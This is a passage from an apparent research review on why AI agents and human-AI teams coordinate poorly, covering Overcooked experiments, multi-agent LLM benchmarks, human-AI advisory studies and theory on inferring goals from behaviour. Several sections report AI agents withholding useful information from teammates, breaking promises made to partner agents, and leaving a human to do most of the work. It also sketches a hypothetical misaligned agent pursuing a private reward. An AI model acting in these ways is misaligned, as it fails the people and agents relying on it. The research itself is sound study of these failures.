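Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of their five kitchens, and others followed them. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) introduced their benchmark in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* because much earlier work had tested agents only in the kitchen they were trained on. Biswas and colleagues took their model of human play from *ZSC Eval*, a toolkit whose scripts train HSP and COLE agents on one kitchen at a time. Yu and colleagues, who invented HSP, did not include Forced Coordination among their five kitchens, so the HSP agent that played there must have been trained later.

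"HSP" in the two columns therefore most likely refers to two different networks produced by the same method. The network trained for Forced Coordination could earn points only by learning to hand over objects or use those it received, while the one trained for Counter Circuit could earn many points without doing either. The difference between the columns is evidence about what training produces in each kitchen, but it doesn't show how a given agent would behave if its partner's help became essential.

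### What an unused onion means

The unused offers in Counter Circuit could have several causes, and some of them may not have been offers at all.

A cook can hold only one object. If a soup finishes while a person is carrying an onion, the person has to put the onion down before fetching a dish. This counts as a trigger because the agent could pick up the onion, but the person may only have wanted free hands and may plan to come back for it.

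This is less of a problem in Forced Coordination, where a person on the left can't reach the pots, so anything they put on the shared counter is almost certainly for the agent. The count of offers in Counter Circuit probably includes more objects that nobody meant to offer, so a larger share would go unused there even if agents were equally responsive in both kitchens. Unintended offers can explain only so much, though, because the agents also ignored the scripted partner, whose routine was to coordinate.

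Some genuine offers are more than the agent can use. A pot takes three onions and then cooks for 20 timesteps, so a person who keeps passing onions soon sends too many. Onions that arrive in the last few seconds of the game are also no use. Such surplus offers may make up part of the 37 to 41 per cent that agents left unused in Forced Coordination.

An agent may also leave an onion because another one is closer. Suppose the agent is 3 steps from the dispenser and 8 steps from the onion on the counter, and both are equally far from the pot. Fetching its own onion saves 5 steps, and the team loses only the time the person spent on the offer. If the distances were reversed, the team would lose the person's time and another 5 steps. Both cases count equally toward the percentage of unused offers.

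The agents should have taken the remaining offers. Misalignment is the least likely explanation for why they didn't, because the agents and their partners received the same reward for each soup. The percentages can't show whether the agents missed the signal or had no routine for cooking a partner's onion.

Teams made only of AI agents can lack such a routine altogether. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with partners that did only part of the work, in a version of the game where a player has to start the pot. One partner put onions in the pots but never started them or served soup. With this partner, an agent trained through self-play fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never started a pot, so it had no soup to put in the dish. The self-play agent did almost nothing when its partner fetched dishes and served soup but never touched an onion.

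Agents trained by fictitious co-play and MEP also stuck to fetching dishes and serving, and did little when their partner was already doing those jobs. An agent with this habit would leave an onion on the counter even if its partner clearly signalled what it was for. Agents can adapt to their partner in this game. *PopGen*'s new agent put about five onions in pots per game when its partner only served, and served about eight soups when its partner did the cooking.

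People in Biswas and colleagues' study played with different agents, so the results here don't establish why those agents ignored onions. They do show that two of the same four training methods can produce agents that have learned only half the task.

### When working separately is good enough

Low interdependence is a failure only if the partners could have done better by relying on each other more. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), which also tests teams made only of AI agents, points out that many different joint plans in Overcooked bring similar returns. If carrying onions round the circuit scores as well as passing them across the middle counter, a team loses nothing when both partners carry their own.

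It is unclear how close the two strategies are in performance on the Counter Circuit layout. In the published version of their paper, Biswas and colleagues write in a figure caption that passing is more efficient, but in the text that both strategies can bring similar rewards. Li and colleagues call passing an advanced technique that improves performance. These claims can all be true, since passing may help skilled partners while beginners lose the benefit by fumbling handovers.

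Two teams with no handovers, and therefore no constructive interdependence, can also differ in whether both members work. A team in which each cook serves three soups scores 120 points, while one in which the person serves three and the agent stands in a corner scores 60.

The score is less helpful when the person makes up for the agent. If a fast player serves six soups alone, the team also gets 120 points. Biswas and colleagues worry about this case, and Carroll and colleagues saw something similar on one side of Asymmetric Advantages, where their agent learned a policy that let a simulated human do most of the hard work. To recognise such a team, researchers need to know how much each cook contributed as well as the score and the number of handovers.

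Ignoring a partner may also do harm that the score doesn't measure. Biswas and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't return a person's attempts to cooperate can erode trust and weaken the team. A person who has given up on passing onions may not try again in a kitchen where passing matters.

Researchers can get around this problem by choosing kitchens where players can't score well by working separately. Sheng and Paleja tested their team-steering method in Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages because they considered high scores there to depend on collaboration. A low score in such a kitchen is better evidence of poor teamwork, although an agent that is bad at cooking would also score low.

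### Rewarding agents for handovers

In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues also added their measure of cooperation to the agents' training. Constructive interdependence rose consistently, and the agents' task performance did not decline.

The agents were probably capable of learning to use a partner's work, since the same kinds of agent did so once training favoured it. The lack of handovers therefore came at least partly from what training had rewarded.

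The result also fits the view that low interdependence can be harmless. If the original agents had been losing many points by working separately, more handovers would probably have raised the score, but the only reported benefit is that the score didn't fall. Clumsy handovers could also explain this, as could agents learning to pass onions that they could have cooked sooner themselves. The non-looping condition stops an agent from collecting the bonus by sending one onion back and forth, but it doesn't prevent a single unnecessary handover.

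A bonus for handovers also gives the agent a goal that its partner doesn't share. Like the private bonus for carrying, it could lead the agent to choose handovers over soups if it were large enough.

### A simple rule that did better

In some kitchens, pairs score lower when they work separately. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, built one called Optional Collaboration. A soup made from a single ingredient earns 30 points and one that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50, with a few extra points for intermediate steps. Cooks can make mixed soups by passing ingredients across a central counter. Passing takes time, but leaving the small extras aside, a pair that makes only mixed soups can serve 40 per cent fewer than a pair that makes only single-ingredient soups and still match its score.

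The researchers wrote two simple rules for playing in this kitchen and had pairs of AI cooks follow them. They also trained two agents, one by fictitious co-play and one whose policy was a small decision tree that people could read. The table shows each pair's score. The trained agents played with the simulated partners from their training.

| Pair of AI cooks | Team score |
|---|---|
| Both follow the collaborative rule | 408 |
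| Both follow the individual rule | 306 |
| Agent trained by fictitious co-play, with a simulated partner | 295 |
| Decision-tree agent, with a simulated partner | 171 |

Following the collaborative rule raised the score by a third. The agent trained by fictitious co-play scored slightly lower than two cooks who followed the individual rule and ignored each other. This result is hard to explain by the difficulty of coordinating, since the individual rule requires no coordination.

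Paleja and colleagues then recruited 50 people and assigned ten to each of five conditions. Everyone played four games in Optional Collaboration and four in a version of Forced Coordination. In some conditions the agent stayed the same. In another condition it retrained between games on the person's recent play, and in another the person could edit its decision tree. Teams in these two conditions improved significantly over the four games in Optional Collaboration, but no condition brought human-AI teams close to 408 there.

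That comparison shows that a much higher score was possible in this kitchen, and that neither trained agent reached it even with a partner it had practised with. It is somewhat unfair to the human teams, because the two cooks that scored 408 already shared a routine, while the people had to work out their partner's habits in a few games of 200 timesteps each. It also doesn't show how well a person would do alongside a cook that follows the collaborative rule.

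Paleja and colleagues also describe a game in Coordination Ring with one of Carroll and colleagues' publicly available agents, which had trained with a model of human play. The person first put an ingredient on the counter for the agent to use. The agent froze for about 80 per cent of the remaining time before putting an onion in a pot, and the team scored 0. When the person instead adopted the agent's routine, with both cooks carrying their own ingredients clockwise round the kitchen, the team scored 40.

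This is only one example, but it rules out an explanation that the percentages in Counter Circuit leave open, namely that the agent declined the ingredient because it had something more useful to do. The agent stood still, which earned nothing. More likely, the person's move had put it in a situation its training had not prepared it for.

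## Why two competent partners can make a weak team

The agent that froze in Coordination Ring could cook, and it and its human partner served soup once the person copied its clockwise routine. Anyone who had seen the agent only with partners that suited it would have called it a good player and might have expected it to be a good partner.

Two partners can each be good at a task and still do badly together. Researchers measure each partner's skill either alone or with a matching partner, but a team's score depends on the pairing. For example, two cooks who are both passers score 10 and two carriers score 8, but a passer and a carrier score 3. Even if the mixed pair scored 0, each cook's measured skill would be the same.

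In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura (2007) study AI agents that keep a running estimate of the reward each of their own actions brings, a method called Q-learning. They prove that such agents reach the best joint result if each has learned the best response to its partners, if that response doesn't rule out the best joint action, and if only one joint action is best. Competence satisfies only the first condition. Two carriers meet it, since carrying is the best response to a carrier, but they can't score 10 while they both carry.

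### Sensible bets that miss each other

With these scores, passing is the better bet only if the chance that the partner will pass is above 5/12. Suppose an agent has practised with partners of whom 30 per cent passed. It expects 5.1 points from passing and 6.5 from carrying, so it carries. The person usually cooks with friends who pass, so they put the chance that the agent will pass at 70 per cent. They expect 7.9 points from passing and 4.5 from carrying, so they pass, and the team scores 3. Both made the better bet given their experience, though both would have been glad to pass. The agent did not carry to avoid risk, since either routine can end in a score of 3.

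The same thing can happen across a whole population of sensible cooks. If a share *x* of them pass and the rest carry, two cooks drawn at random score on average

10*x*² + 8(1 − *x*)² + 6*x*(1 − *x*) = 12*x*² − 10*x* + 8

The average is 8 when no cooks pass and 6 when half of them do, even though passing is the better routine for a matched pair. It rises above 8 again only when more than five in six cooks pass. Teaching some people or agents a better way to cook can therefore make the average team worse for a while.

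Noticing the mismatch may not end it either. If the person and the agent both notice it and switch to each other's routine, the person now carries, the agent now passes, and they score 3 again. If each instead switches with a probability of one half, they need two attempts on average before exactly one of them changes. If one partner never switches, the other can end the mismatch by switching once, so two adaptable partners can take longer to agree than an adaptable one and a stubborn one.

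### Training beside a partner who is still learning

An agent may also learn the worse routine because its partner is still experimenting at the time. A standard example is the climbing game, in which two agents simultaneously choose action *a*, *b* or *c* and both receive the number in the cell for their pair of actions.

| | Partner chooses *a* | Partner chooses *b* | Partner chooses *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
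| **Agent chooses *a*** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses *b*** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent chooses *c*** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both choose *a*. Early in training, though, the partner picks at random, so *a* averages (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3, *b* averages −5.7 and *c* averages 1.7. The agent therefore learns to favour *c*, which can never score more than 5.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call this the shadowed equilibrium problem. One joint choice shadows another if the worst score possible when a single agent abandons it is higher than the worst score possible when a single agent abandons the other. The score can be as low as −30 when one agent abandons the pair of *a*s, but never below 0 when one abandons the pair of *c*s, so the pair of *c*s shadows the pair of *a*s.

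The agents may still improve once they stop experimenting. If the partner settles on *c*, the agent does better by moving to *b*, for 6 points, and the partner then does better by joining it there, for 7. They stop there because whoever tries *a* alone gets −30. Agents that have already found *a* can also abandon it. If the partner plays something other than *a* in a share *e* of its moves, split evenly between *b* and *c*, then *a* is worth 11 − 26*e* and *c* is worth 2.5*e*. When *e* is above about 39 per cent, *c* looks better than *a*.

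Passing and carrying don't fit the formal definition, because a mismatch earns the same score whichever routine a cook abandons. If a partner chose between the two routines at random, passing would look better, averaging 6.5 points to carrying's 5.5. But an untrained agent chooses individual moves, not whole routines, and a handover earns points only if the partner picks up the onion, takes it to a pot and finishes the soup. If the partner uses passed onions only a quarter of the time and otherwise carries, passing averages 4.75 and carrying 6.75. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) describes a similar trap in which matched choices earn 10 or 5, mixed choices earn 1, and the agents have many other actions to try. Once both agents have learned the choice that earns 5, the better one looks even worse than it did during random exploration.

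One remedy is for agents to be optimistic about their partners. In a method by Lauer and Riedmiller that Matignon and colleagues review, each agent records only the highest reward each action has produced. In the climbing game, it would record 11 for *a* and 7 for *b*, and choose *a*. Optimism fails when chance also affects the reward. If two *b*s yield either 14 or 0 at random, an optimistic agent records 14 for *b* and prefers it, although *b* averages only 7 even when the partner also chooses it.

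This may help explain why agents trained through self-play learn to carry onions themselves in kitchens where handovers are optional. It is a guess, because Matignon and colleagues study agents that can't observe their partners' actions, whereas agents in the original Overcooked kitchens see everything. If the guess is right, the agents keep carrying after training, even though the experimenting has stopped. A willing person would then pass onions to an agent that learned to carry because its early partners wasted the ones it passed.

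### Half a map each

Partners who agree on a plan can still fail when each has information the other needs and must put it into words. The most direct evidence comes from teams made up entirely of AI agents.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had 32 language models solve small mazes. Each model worked alone, first with the full map and then with two partial maps that each hid about half of the squares but together showed the whole maze. Finally, two copies of the model got one partial map each and had to agree on every move by exchanging messages. The second condition shows whether a model can combine the two maps at all.

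The researchers scored each attempt by the fraction of the route it covered, so a pair that stopped 2 steps short on an 8-step route would score 0.75. Half of the models were close to perfect with the full map, and only about a third did significantly worse with the two partial maps. Nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. For most models, working with the other agent was therefore harder than handling two maps.

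In a transcript that Davidson and colleagues print, one copy of grok-3 gave positions as row and then column without saying so, and a second copy read them as column and then row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so nothing looked wrong at first. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), the first agreed and apologised for having suggested that square, even though its own map showed it as open.

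These pairs don't fit the definition of incompatible policies, which requires each policy to do well with a matching partner. Each model was paired with a copy of itself, the closest possible match, and the pairs still did badly. The models could solve mazes, but many lacked a reliable way to establish what their words referred to. Pairs of different models could do even worse. For example, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini each scored higher with a copy of itself than with the other.

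A team's score also depended on who spoke first. When the stronger model o3 worked with gpt-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did. When paired with a copy of itself, o3 began by setting out a coordinate system, giving its position and asking for what it couldn't see. When gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly imitated its looser style.

Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write a single opening message before a weaker model took over. This raised scores substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the map and so couldn't have given the whole route. The longer two weak models had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. The weaker models could evidently use a clear way of describing the maze when a partner supplied one, even if they did not propose one themselves.

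### Two programmers, one program

In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues give two AI agents a more realistic job. Each agent has to add one feature to the same open-source software, working on its own copy of the code, and the two can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the agents' changes and run the tests for both features. The features are compatible, since the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, but they often require changes to the same lines.

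Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent assigned both features. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Some of this drop would be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each agent succeeded independently 83 per cent of the time, two agents would both succeed in about 69 per cent of tasks. Three would all succeed in about 57 per cent and four in about 47 per cent, but the larger teams succeeded less often than that.

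The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messages reduced clashes between edits, especially when an agent stated its plan in its first turn, but did not significantly change the agents' success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where to edit from what to build. Two agents could agree on line numbers without ever discussing the values their code had to share.

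The researchers also read 50 failed runs closely. They attributed 42 per cent of the failures to expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as though that work didn't exist. This report calls these missed signals. Another 32 per cent came from commitment, where agents didn't do what they had promised, and 26 per cent from communication, such as questions that got no answer.

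Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange that shows how hard such failures can be to classify. One agent warned its partner that their versions would clash if the partner added both a shared heading and the first agent's own code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's code, and did so. It had plainly received the warning and may even have been trying to help by including the other agent's work, but its reply gives no sign that it understood why this would cause a clash.

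A separate experiment suggests that some capable agents hold back information that would help the team. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of language models instructed to maximise their joint revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. The experimenters automated one side of the agents' communication so they could tell whether agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. Less able models gained more from explicit instructions on how to work together, which roughly doubled their performance.

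### Newer models and unreliable reports

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer, on 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports contradict the facts. For example, a helper relying on old data may report that a new version of a service works, while the service's own dashboard shows it failing.

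The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28.7 per cent of the tasks, although it passed about two-thirds of the individual checks. Both it and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58 per cent of the checks on closing actions, such as releasing a file they had locked or handing over a job. An agent gains little from these actions, but its partners may be unable to continue without them. Across all 15 models, the success rate was 28.1 per cent when an agent only had to investigate a contradiction, and 11.0 per cent when it also had to fix the problem.

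This is weaker evidence about teamwork than the maze and coding experiments provide. The other agents are only prewritten logs and messages, and no version of the tasks leaves out the contradictions, so the results can't show how much better the same model would do alone. A 20-step limit also accounted for part of the difficulty. When Lai and colleagues raised it to 60, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 12.8 to 30.7 per cent.

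Newer models do better on other tests of cooperation. In Anthropic's experiment with facts scattered among agents, groups of Mythos 5 agents usually found the better option, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote Overcooked policies that worked well with unfamiliar partners. The poor results from 2025 therefore probably don't show how well current models work together. Individual skill still doesn't guarantee good handovers, though.

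### People with AI advisers

The broadest evidence on human-AI teams comes from tasks quite unlike Overcooked, often ones where a person makes a decision with advice from an AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives these differences as 0.64 and −0.23 standard deviations.

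Decision tasks tended to show losses, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combination typically beat both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) repeats an example from the review in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. A person who always followed the AI would have matched its 73 per cent, so people must have overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice. If the AI and the person made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right in 1 − (0.27 × 0.45), or about 88 per cent, of cases. No team could count on reaching that figure, because it would have to know each time which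 of the two to believe.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues that suggests how such losses arise. The study found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. This is a subtle kind of missed signal, since the doctors saw and understood the advice but misjudged how much it should change their minds.

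The experiments in the 2024 review date from 2020 to 2023, and the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only those from 2022 and 2023. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, automated the review so that it adds new studies as they appear, and again found that human-AI teams on average beat people alone but do worse than the better partner alone. These averages are weak evidence about partners who act at the same time. A person can ignore an adviser, but partners working at once can get in each other's way, as when one cook blocks another from reaching the pot.

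### What dividing the work costs anyway

A team can also do worse than a single agent without any misunderstanding between partners, because even perfectly matched partners have to exchange messages, hand things over and wait. If two agents share a limit of 100 steps and use 20 on messages, only 80 remain for the work.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, measured how much dividing the work affects teams made only of AI agents. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The table uses figures from their preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The separate agents never communicate, and a final step only joins their answers. In the other teams shown, a coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results.

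| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with separate agents | Relative change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Unlike the Minecraft tasks, financial analysis divides naturally, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

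In the case with the 70 per cent loss, each separate agent had a smaller share of the budget for a job that needed one continuous line of work. The agents sent each other no messages and shared no workspace, so misread messages and interference cannot explain the loss.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents was unlikely to help once a single agent succeeded in more than about 45 per cent of cases. They call this a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. It correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 per cent of the configurations they used to check it. However, teamwork does not always help when a single agent scores low, as the coordinator's result on command-line tasks shows.

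*PACE* (2026) warns that such thresholds are hard to establish, partly because scores near the top of a scale have less room to rise. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, and so does a rise from 90 to 93 per cent. The second gain looks much smaller in percentage points, which could make it seem that teamwork stops helping capable agents.

A team's design can also make dividing work look less effective than it is. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested AI teams that serve a simulated customer and found that a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability when the simulator stayed the same. The customer revealed information gradually, so nobody could divide the job in advance. But the team's planner also never saw the descriptions of the tools that another agent used, and when the planner ordered a change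 to data, that agent carried out the order exactly as issued only 25 per cent of the time. A better-informed planner might have narrowed the gap.

It helps to separate two losses. Let *S* be what one agent achieves alone, *J*\* the best result the pair could achieve, and *J* what the pair achieves. Then

*S* − *J* = (*S* − *J*\*) + (*J*\* − *J*)

The first bracket is the cost of dividing the work, which is negative when division helps. The second is miscoordination. In CooperBench, *S* is about 50 per cent and *J* about 25, but nobody has measured *J*\*, so we can't attribute the whole 25-point gap to miscoordination. The failures Khatua and colleagues describe suggest that some of it is. The maze experiment controls for part of the cost of dividing the work by giving a single agent both partial maps, but that agent doesn't have to spend turns on conversation.

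Dividing the work can't explain why a mismatched passer and carrier score 3 in a kitchen where two cooks can score 10, because the 10 already includes any time spent on handovers. It also can't easily explain why Carroll and colleagues' agents scored higher with people after training on a model of human play, since the teams divided the same work with or without that training.

### When a person makes up the difference

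A team's score can also make the AI partner look better than it is. Suppose an agent always carries, and the person passes for two rounds, notices the problem and carries for the remaining eight. The team scores 2 × 3 + 8 × 8 = 70 points. If the person had kept passing, it would have scored 30. The agent did the same thing in both games, so the extra 40 points came from the person. An agent that switched to passing after two rounds would have brought the team to 86 without the person changing.

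Something like this probably happened in Coordination Ring, where people worked around the MEP agent's fixed route. In kitchens where one cook can do everything, a person can also compensate by doing more of the cooking.

Scores may also fail to show the burden a poor partner places on the person. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), had people play with a rule-based agent and with one trained by Other-Play, the method designed for coordination with strangers. The scores didn't differ significantly, yet people clearly preferred the rule-based agent and generally viewed the trained one negatively. They may have had to work harder to get a similar score with the trained agent, or just found its hints baffling.

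## What watching a team can and cannot reveal

The people who disliked their trained partner in Hanabi could say so afterwards, but someone who has only a recording of a game must work out from the moves what each player wanted and believed.

### From goals to moves

An agent's behaviour depends on its goal, its beliefs and how it chooses actions given both. Two agents with different goals can behave the same way if their beliefs or ways of choosing also differ. An observer therefore can't determine an agent's goal from its behaviour without knowing or assuming something about its beliefs and how it chooses actions.

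The first premise holds if we use "belief" loosely. An Overcooked agent may be a neural network that stores nothing resembling a belief, but an observer can still ask what expectations would fit its behavior.

The onion on the counter illustrates the second premise. Each agent in the table walks past it to the dispenser, which is a sensible choice given that agent's goal and belief.

| | Goal | Belief about the onion on the counter | Reason for walking past |
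|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned agent** | Points for onions it brings from the dispenser to a pot itself | The person left it for the agent to cook | Cooking it would earn the agent nothing |
| **Agent that misses the signal** | Soups for the team | The person put it down for a moment and will come back for it | Fetching another onion helps more than taking the person's |
| **Agent with no handover routine** | Soups for the team | The person left it for the agent, but only onions straight from the dispenser make soup | Picking it up would waste time |

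The last belief sounds odd, but it fits an agent that never cooked a partner's onion in training and so treats those onions as useless.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how many numbers describe an agent's behaviour with how many are needed to explain it. If there are |*S*| possible situations and |*A*| actions, |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) numbers describe everything the agent does. Describing its goal, its patience and its beliefs about what each action leads to takes 1 + |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) + |*S*|²|*A*| numbers. In a toy kitchen with 10 situations and 6 actions, an observer would have to work out 651 unknown numbers from 50 known ones, even after assuming a particular way in which the agent chooses its actions.

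Observers cannot fully determine an agent's reward from its behaviour, even if its beliefs are correct and it chooses perfectly. Suppose an agent earns the usual points for soup, plus 1 point whenever it reaches for an onion with empty hands, and loses 1 point when the onion leaves its hands or the game ends. In an ordinary kitchen every reach produces an onion, so the extra points cancel and the agent plays exactly as it would for soup alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that any amount of recorded behaviour determines a rational agent's reward only up to additions of this kind. But if the dispenser runs out, the agent has a reason to keep reaching into it, because each attempt earns a point that it never loses.

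### Any goal will fit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They divide an agent into a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy, π, looks for a pair that satisfies

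*p*(*R*) = π

Any reward function *R* can be paired with a planner that produces the agent's policy π. The proof is short, because a planner that produces π for every reward also produces it for *R*. More footage can't help identify the agent's reward function, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit perfectly but explain nothing. They use a reward function, *R*_π, that gives 1 point for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other. They also use a greedy planner, *p*_g, that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

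| Pair | What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*_π, 0) | Nothing | It follows π whatever its goal |
| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | To make exactly the moves it makes | Perfectly |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | To make any other moves | As badly as possible |

The pair (*p*_g, *R*_π) explains every step the agent takes in the kitchen, including walking past the onion, as what the agent wants to do at that moment. The minus signs can also reverse a sensible explanation, since an agent that wants to serve soup and plans well makes the same moves as one that wants to prevent soup and plans as badly as it can.

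### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

These explanations look contrived, and the usual way to reject such explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Any pair that fits already contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to output the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero. If *K* is complexity and *c* is the length of these additions, then

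*K*(*p*_π, 0) ≤ *K*(simplest pair that fits) + *c*

The degenerate pair is thus almost as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds very little complexity, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants soup from one that hates it. The size of *c* depends on the programming language, and the argument works only in a language where these basic steps are short.

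Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it has to specify every human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. For a scripted cook with a short program, the true explanation may be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but an observer still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

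Their solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. She calls. She may want the money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. If Alice were a computer program, her code might reveal whether she was calculating the odds or judging Bob's confidence. If she is human, they suggest watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, though they add that interpreting her choice would still require normative assumptions.

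### What a few assumptions make possible

Seeing Alice play with Bob's cards face up would help an observer infer her goal, because the observer would know what she believed. Conversely, an observer who knows the goal can infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. The researchers used where the players aimed their serves, along with some restrictions on what they might believe, to infer how the players thought each choice affected their chances.

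Observing an agent in varied situations can help to identify its goals. Rawat and Rust also report a proof by Cao and colleagues that an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards, apart from a constant. Cao and colleagues assume that the agent is rational, so their result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that observing more environments is not enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar result for beliefs. If an agent responds almost optimally to each of a wide range of changes to its environment, its responses determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its goal.

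An observer who misjudges what a person believes can infer the wrong goal. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly. The person prefers to see it move left, away from the treasure, because they wrongly think that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. An observer who assumes that the person understands how the grid works will conclude that they value something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this mistake by estimating separately what the person wants and how well the person expects things to go from each position. Under the paper's assumptions, this recovers the right goal even when the person's beliefs are false.

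Irrational behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their path doesn't reveal the preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### Inferring which job a partner has taken on

Inverse planning uses such assumptions. The observer lists what a person might be trying to do, calculates how someone with each aim would act, and infers the most likely aim from the person's actions. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes this as a standard model of how people infer what others think and want.

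Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, built AI cooks that use inverse planning on their partners, in kitchens inspired by Overcooked. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, considers every way of assigning the available jobs to the cooks. With two cooks and two jobs there are four assignments, including those in which both cooks do the same job. After watching a series of moves, each cook updates the probability of an assignment by Bayes' rule:

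*P*(assignment | moves) ∝ *P*(assignment) × Πₜ *P*(movesₜ | assignment)

A cook is more likely to make a move that helps with the job the assignment gives that cook. The move's probability is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the move's value for that job and β measures how reliably the cook picks good moves. At β = 0 the cook moves at random, and as β grows the cook approaches perfect play.

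A person who has just put an onion on the counter may be passing it to the agent and about to fetch another, or may be freeing their hands to get a dish. Suppose the agent initially assigns these equal probabilities, and the onion and dish dispensers are in opposite directions. If a step towards the dispenser the person needs is worth 1 more than a step away from it, then with Wu and colleagues' β of 1.3, the probability of a step towards the onions is 79 per cent if the person is passing and 21 per cent if they want a dish. After one such step, the agent's estimate of the probability that the person is passing rises to 79 per cent, and after two, to 93 per cent.

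After choosing the most likely assignment, the cook plans its own move. If its partner has a different job, it plans around the partner. If they share a job, it works out the best joint plan and does its own part. This joint planning leads the cooks to pass objects over counters.

The table shows the average results for teams of two identical AI cooks, over three recipes in each of three kitchens. A game ended after 100 timesteps if the cooks hadn't finished.

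| Method | Timesteps taken | Share of jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% |
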